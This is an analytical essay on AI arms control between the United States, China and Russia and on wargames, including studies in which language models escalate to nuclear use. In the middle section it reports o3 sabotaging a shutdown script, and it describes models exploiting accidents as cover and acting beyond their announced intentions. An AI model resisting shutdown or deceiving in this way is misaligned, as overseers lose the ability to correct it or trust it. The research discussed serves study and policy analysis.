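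A crisis hotline is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls on the existing military hotline. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that junior officers in China's rigid hierarchy can't take the initiative. Nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have chosen a response, she wrote, "which may take days if not longer". An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes. A new hotline won't help unless Beijing gives someone permission to use it.

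### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose going any further. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They first argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, that China is planning to invade Taiwan, and that AI is a means to such ends. They conclude that a treaty on AI would do nothing to resolve the conflict.

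They give two reasons why Beijing nevertheless favours limits. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will enforce a treaty on American companies while the Communist Party makes sure nobody enforces it in China. The second is that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it benefits if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

Their technical argument is that negotiators would be treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, when one model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein without any change an inspector could see. They don't think a treaty can cap or inspect any of the things that matter, which are computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity.

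They also point out that Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles, that the Soviet Union violated its arms agreements, and that "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, sometimes helped countries toward a bomb. They recommend that the United States and its allies instead deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as much of the technology as possible while developing it themselves as fast as they can. They cite estimates that the West will control critical inputs for another five to ten years.

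Parts of the sceptics' case are strong. Software is hard to inspect, and advocates of arms control have no complete answer to that problem. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good precedent for the cheating the sceptics expect.

The argument about motive is weaker. A country that was behind and only wanted to be safe would also want to slow down the leader, so China's support for limits doesn't show that it intends to cheat. The history is also less helpful than it looks. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so the failure was one of enforcement rather than inspection.

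Dodge and Hochberg's evidence also counts against their own remedy. They describe an alleged scheme to misstate the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations that sought to use such chips through cloud services. If Washington can't stop the chips from reaching China, denial will fail for much the same reasons as a treaty. Learning to track them would give Washington part of what a treaty inspector would need. If China is the only danger, Dodge and Hochberg could fairly reply that even a partly evaded embargo slows China without binding the United States, while a treaty that can be evaded binds only the side that honours it.

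Dodge and Hochberg don't think China is the only danger. They report an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Dodge and Hochberg call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such technology, but they also recommend going as fast as possible. Denying chips to China would not make an American system obey its operators, and going faster leaves less time to find out whether it will.

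### Limits on use

Melanie Sisson of Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai set out a narrower approach in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026. A US-Chinese dialogue that began in 2019 brought the two experts together, and its work helps to inform official talks.

Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered it. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack the systems that command them, with further protection for energy,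 finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, he warns, both countries could use the same phrase to justify very different degrees of autonomy, as Bessent's account of Shenzhen illustrates.

These proposals avoid many of Dodge and Hochberg's objections because they restrict what a government does with AI, not what it owns, so nobody has to count models or inspect laboratories. Governments also have less incentive to cheat, because one that let software attack a rival's nuclear command without human approval would risk a nuclear war it hadn't decided to fight.

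The rule is a promise about use, which is hard to check before someone breaks it. It also leaves each government free to order such an attack deliberately, and in a war over Taiwan either might want to. A planner who hopes to blind the other side at the start may prefer software that can exploit an opening faster than a person can approve it. For that planner, following the rule would mean giving up a military advantage, so accepting it would be more informative than the Shenzhen pledge. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

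### Commitments that would cost something

Some commitments at the end of the Cold War did reveal something about intentions. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. Gorbachev also needed to save money, so reassurance was not the only purpose of the cuts, but he could have saved it in ways that did less to reduce the Soviet ability to attack.

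An equivalent for military AI would have to burden a cheater as well as an honest government. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021, would not do this on its own, because a cheater could sign it and keep the software. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy. Armed forces would record the human decision behind every attack and store a digital fingerprint of each record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the record and compare it with the fingerprint. They would not need to examine the weapon's software to check whether a person had chosen the target. Armies would strongly dislike this, because the same records could be evidence of war crimes.

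Beijing could make one of its most revealing concessions by letting a duty officer answer an American call and share facts without asking the leadership first. This would cost almost no money, but the party would have to give up some control over its army during a crisis. Washington could offer to relax particular chip controls in return for inspections of large Chinese data centres, and accept the same inspections at home. Moscow could accept outside monitoring of autonomous weapons near its borders, although this is hard to imagine while the war in Ukraine lasts.

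None of the three has publicly offered anything like this. The United States and Russia have both publicly resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. China has refused in the related area of nuclear arms control, suspending talks with Washington in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It also has little reason to accept limits on warheads, since it has just over 600 while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

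Nobody has really tested China's position on autonomous weapons, though. Its diplomats can support a ban in Geneva while they expect Washington and Moscow to block one, so they never have to say whether they would accept a definition that covered weapons the PLA wants. Washington could find out by making an offer. In 1981 Reagan proposed to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Many people thought he had chosen the terms because Moscow was sure to reject them. Moscow did reject them at first, but Gorbachev accepted them six years later.

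## Wargames and experiments

No two great powers have yet gone through a crisis in which AI made important decisions, so researchers simulate such crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, defines a wargame as having human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Because the designers write each side's instructions, they know what each side wants and can test whether two sides that mean no harm can still end up at war.

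### RAND's game of thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a single wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda retold the game move by move for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body.

China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. They then held exercises with Japan around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan holds and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched, but its AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which made no sense to the Americans.

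When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, the fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had gone on.

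China had coercive aims from the start, so this wasn't a war between two frightened states, but neither side foresaw how the war would develop. The Chinese side may have thought that attacking machines was low-risk because nobody died, but the attack brought out the forces that killed a crew. The RAND researchers also concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. They expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting an enemy's signals, especially signs of de-escalation.

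The study considered a force safest when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most dangerous when machines make the decisions and people do the fighting. In the game, the Americans and Japanese were closer to the safe arrangement, and they lost the initiative. An officer who took that result seriously would have a reason to hand more decisions to software, even if he only wanted to defend his country.

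One game can't establish much, and people presumably had to invent what the imaginary AI would do. Players also misread each other without any AI. In a 2014 simulation for the US Department of Defense, the Chinese side moved nuclear missiles out of their garrison to protect them. The American side took this as a show of resolve and sent missile submarines to sea. China later moved its own missile submarines as a deliberate signal, but the Americans didn't notice. To learn whether AI makes such mistakes more common, researchers would have to run the same game with and without it.

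### A malfunction in the Taiwan Strait

Schneider has run games about AI and escalation for several years. The Hoover Institution's (2023) briefing for players sets one of them in 2026, during a fictitious crisis between the United States and China. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing a top Chinese general in a later version, held in Washington with congressional staffers and China specialists.

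In Keating's game, American, Australian and Japanese ships had gathered near Taiwan after an American arms sale. A Chinese commander asked permission to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system could fire faster than any human, but it had never been used in combat and had reached only 95% accuracy in tests. Keating's team switched it on but required a human order before it fired. Despite this safeguard, it malfunctioned a few days later and killed American troops.

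All the groups kept a person in control of firing, however dangerous the crisis became, even though the organisers assured them the system was reliable. This is some evidence that people who work on security policy fear losing control of such weapons. But Washington staffers played the Chinese generals, and real Chinese generals might act differently.

The malfunction was scripted to happen despite human approval. The game can therefore show how a team reacts to an accident, but not whether human approval prevents accidents.

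### How people judge a machine's mistake

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) used two survey experiments to study how American national security experts react to accidents involving a rival's weapons. The experts read different versions of a story, and the researchers compared their answers. The experts thought an accident in which a rival's AI weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than one involving only human operators.

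A government might retaliate even if it believes its rival's explanation that the incident was an accident, perhaps because it blames the rival for fielding an unreliable machine. In that case, a hotline message blaming a software failure would calm the crisis less than one blaming a tired officer. However, the experiments measured opinions about an imaginary event, and a president who had to order real strikes might be more careful.

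The experts were also less willing to use force when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. If real officials share this distrust, it would give some protection against false alarms from software, though perhaps less as they get used to the software.

A government might also give up control on purpose. Experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because they leave humans less room to back down. Their later paper, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Automated threats might appeal both to a weak state that feared attack and to an aggressor that wanted to keep others from intervening.

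CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a randomised game from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers gave one group an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and told the other that those capabilities were unknown. Purple's moves were fixed in advance and escalated from a dispute at sea to missile strikes on Green's airfields and early-warning radars.

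In the first round, players picked three of 24 responses, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures. The players who didn't know Purple's capabilities used more diplomacy because they wanted to clear up the uncertainty.

CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes well beyond this result. With about 15 players in each group, the share choosing a given response would have to differ by roughly 36 percentage points between groups to be statistically significant, so the game could have missed a fairly large effect. The game also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, and it included no AI that malfunctioned or forced a decision in seconds.

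### Early experiments with language models

Human experts are expensive and busy, so some researchers have replaced them in wargames with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, one model played all eight imaginary countries over two weeks of game time. Each day, every country chose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored the choices for escalation. They repeated each starting scenario ten times with each model.

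All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, Schneider, who worked on the study, later told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general known for his enthusiasm for bombing. She and her team suspect that the models learned this from books and articles, which cover wars far more fully than disputes that never escalated.

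*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis over Taiwan. Players first advised whether to let a new American weapon fire automatically or only pick targets. They then recommended a response after learning that the president had chosen automatic fire and that the weapon had killed Chinese personnel by mistake. The models' recommendations matched the experts' on about half of the 21 possible actions.

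The models and the human players differed on the rest, by an amount that depended on the model and the method. The same model became more or less aggressive depending on whether the researchers asked it to write out a discussion among the players or simply to state the team's decision. Changing who the imaginary players were had little effect on the models, even when the prompt described the players as pacifists. Later writers often cite the study as proof that models are more warlike than people, without mentioning how much the results depended on the way the researchers asked for a decision.

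### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play much longer games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in crises over allies, resources, territory and the survival of a government. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

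On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

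At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Strategic weapons are aimed at the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached or passed each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
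| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all six wins coming in games with a deadline would be about 3%. But the scenarios also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

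These deadlines meant that the game would soon end, at a known point, and the side behind would lose. They didn't test hurried decisions, because the models had no less time to think on each turn. The situation is closer to the problem in repeated games, where restraint benefits a player only if there will be later rounds. A leader who expects to lose office or a province on a known date might reason the same way, with or without AI.

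GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it reached that level twice when accidents generated by the program made an already extreme choice worse. In one game it ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into a full strategic attack. That was possible only because the model had already chosen to use nuclear weapons.

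Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Even a small chance of error adds up over many decisions. With a hypothetical 5% chance of error per decision, a 16-turn game between two players would have about an 80% chance of at least one accident.

The opponent had no way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and the models sometimes took advantage of this. After one of its own accidents, Claude wrote that the incident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats. A real government could do the same, so its rival has reason to doubt a claim that an attack was an accident, even when the claim is true.

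Claude also used its reputation well. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once the fighting escalated, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, although Claude's notes show that it was often deliberate. So a player can mistake aggression for incompetence, as well as the reverse. GPT-5.2's restraint also misled its rivals, and Gemini was still predicting that GPT-5.2 would hold back on the turn when GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

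Claude sometimes recognised a security dilemma. In one game it wrote that both sides might be mistaking each other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another it described the spiral of escalation it was in and then escalated sharply, because it thought backing down would invite challenges from every rival.

### GT-HarmBench

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger number of simpler decisions. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a well-known game. Each of 15 models played against a copy of itself. On average, the two copies reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of the stories.

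In one story, a prisoner's dilemma, the defence minister of a medium-sized country must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones and rapid deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment. The table gives the results for five of the models and includes chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down but both lose badly if neither does.

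| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Self-interested players should cooperate more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did the opposite. They were evidently responding to something in the stories other than the payoffs, perhaps moral cues. That may be a good trait in an adviser, but it makes these models poor stand-ins for the calculating governments assumed in game theory.

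The wording affected the models' choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they left only the numbers, the models chose the selfish option in the prisoner's dilemma about 91% of the time. A staff officer who summarised a crisis for an AI adviser as a table of gains and losses might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described the people involved.

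The researchers then told six of the models about various ways to help the players cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only three. In the game of chicken, mutual disasters rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages, because models often pressed on after learning that their opponent would back down.

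Reassurance can go wrong in the same way between governments, as in Jervis's deterrence model. But the mediator was only a few sentences in the models' prompt, and nothing in it suggested the mediator was dishonest. Washington and Beijing would have to find a mediator they both trusted.

### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from Payne's. Both work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players act for Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list.

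At first both sides avoided war, though there were demonstrations of nuclear weapons. The researchers then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. When the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

These results weaken the idea that AI players escalate regardless of their goals. Weapons and rivalry alone did not lead to nuclear attacks in these games, and the attacks came only after one side was given an ambitious goal. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the free choice of goals or the absence of a menu explains the difference from Payne's games. They propose to find out by running one model a few hundred times and varying the two features separately.

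Payne's transcripts contain some support for their suspicion. Claude justified one nuclear threat by citing its role as the aggressor and an instruction that its opportunity might not come again. Such reasoning is weaker support than Payne claims for the theory that rising and declining powers fight before the balance shifts, because the scenario's instructions had practically supplied it.

Users can also make models less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple, non-technical changes greatly reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame. If rewriting a model's instructions can reduce escalation this much, there is good reason to test the instructions an army will actually use.

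Repeating a game doesn't remove a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes a hundred weighings precise but wrong. In a set of Napoleonic games, their model always had France invade Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. When a model repeats history in this way, researchers may learn more about its training data than about the crisis they are simulating.

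The models in both large studies are also old. Cobben and colleagues could not rerun Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Pro because their makers had withdrawn them. In December 2026, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presented a new test, developed with CSIS, of how leading models answer nuclear-policy questions. Such tests will need repeating with each generation of models, since a model's behaviour depends on how its makers trained it.

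### Players who risk nothing

Players in a wargame may be bolder than real leaders because their decisions can't kill anyone or lose them an election. League and Dawson add that games push people to act when a real government might wait. Fear of nuclear war seems to have restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but a chatbot playing a leader has no family at risk.

This objection is strongest against the raw rates. The 95% rate of nuclear use in Payne's games can't be used to estimate how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. The objection is weaker against comparisons within an experiment. If both groups in a survey are equally reckless, the difference between their answers still comes from the one thing the researchers changed, unless real danger would affect the two groups' answers differently.

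A model's choices in a wargame can differ from a government's. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are. A government also has rival ministries and frightened allies, which a single prompt can't reproduce. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no state is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

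Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make that decision. His results are more relevant to the advice officers get from these models. According to Keating, the general who commands US forces in South Korea has told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT for help with command decisions. A model that never suggests a concession could narrow the options a commander considers, even if he makes every decision himself.

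Machine speed is still the least tested of the dangers. Keating reports a scenario from the nuclear policy scholar Stephen Herzog, in which an American long-range missile fails to launch and an AI battle manager reassigns the missile's target to a submarine near the Chinese coast. This might be efficient, but it could cut China's time to judge the attack from minutes to seconds. Researchers could test the effect of this lost time fairly easily by giving human teams the same warning but different amounts of time to respond.

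Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame run on language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One reason is that the same model may both play a side and decide what its moves achieve, so an error in judging the outcome can itself cause escalation. Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI advisers, which is sensible because even a single, rare bad result is useful for that purpose.

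### Motives that the designer assigns

In most of these games, the designers gave the players at least part of their motives. Payne briefed one side's leader to tolerate risk, and League and Dawson told Red to win its dispute. The players also started with AI in their arsenals, so they never had to decide whether to pay for it. Their choices therefore can't explain why the United States, China or Russia decided to build such systems.

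A wargame can show that a path to disaster is possible. If two teams with purely defensive instructions fought a war after a malfunction, that result would refute the claim that only an aggressor can cause one. It wouldn't show how likely such a war is, because the designers choose how often malfunctions happen and how much time the teams have.

Wargame designers could study motive more directly by assigning it at random. They could tell half of the teams to seek only security and the other half to take territory, then ask outside experts to identify the greedy teams from their conduct. If the experts classified each kind of team correctly 55% of the time, a team they called greedy would have a 55% chance of being greedy, up from only 50% before their judgment, however confident the experts felt.
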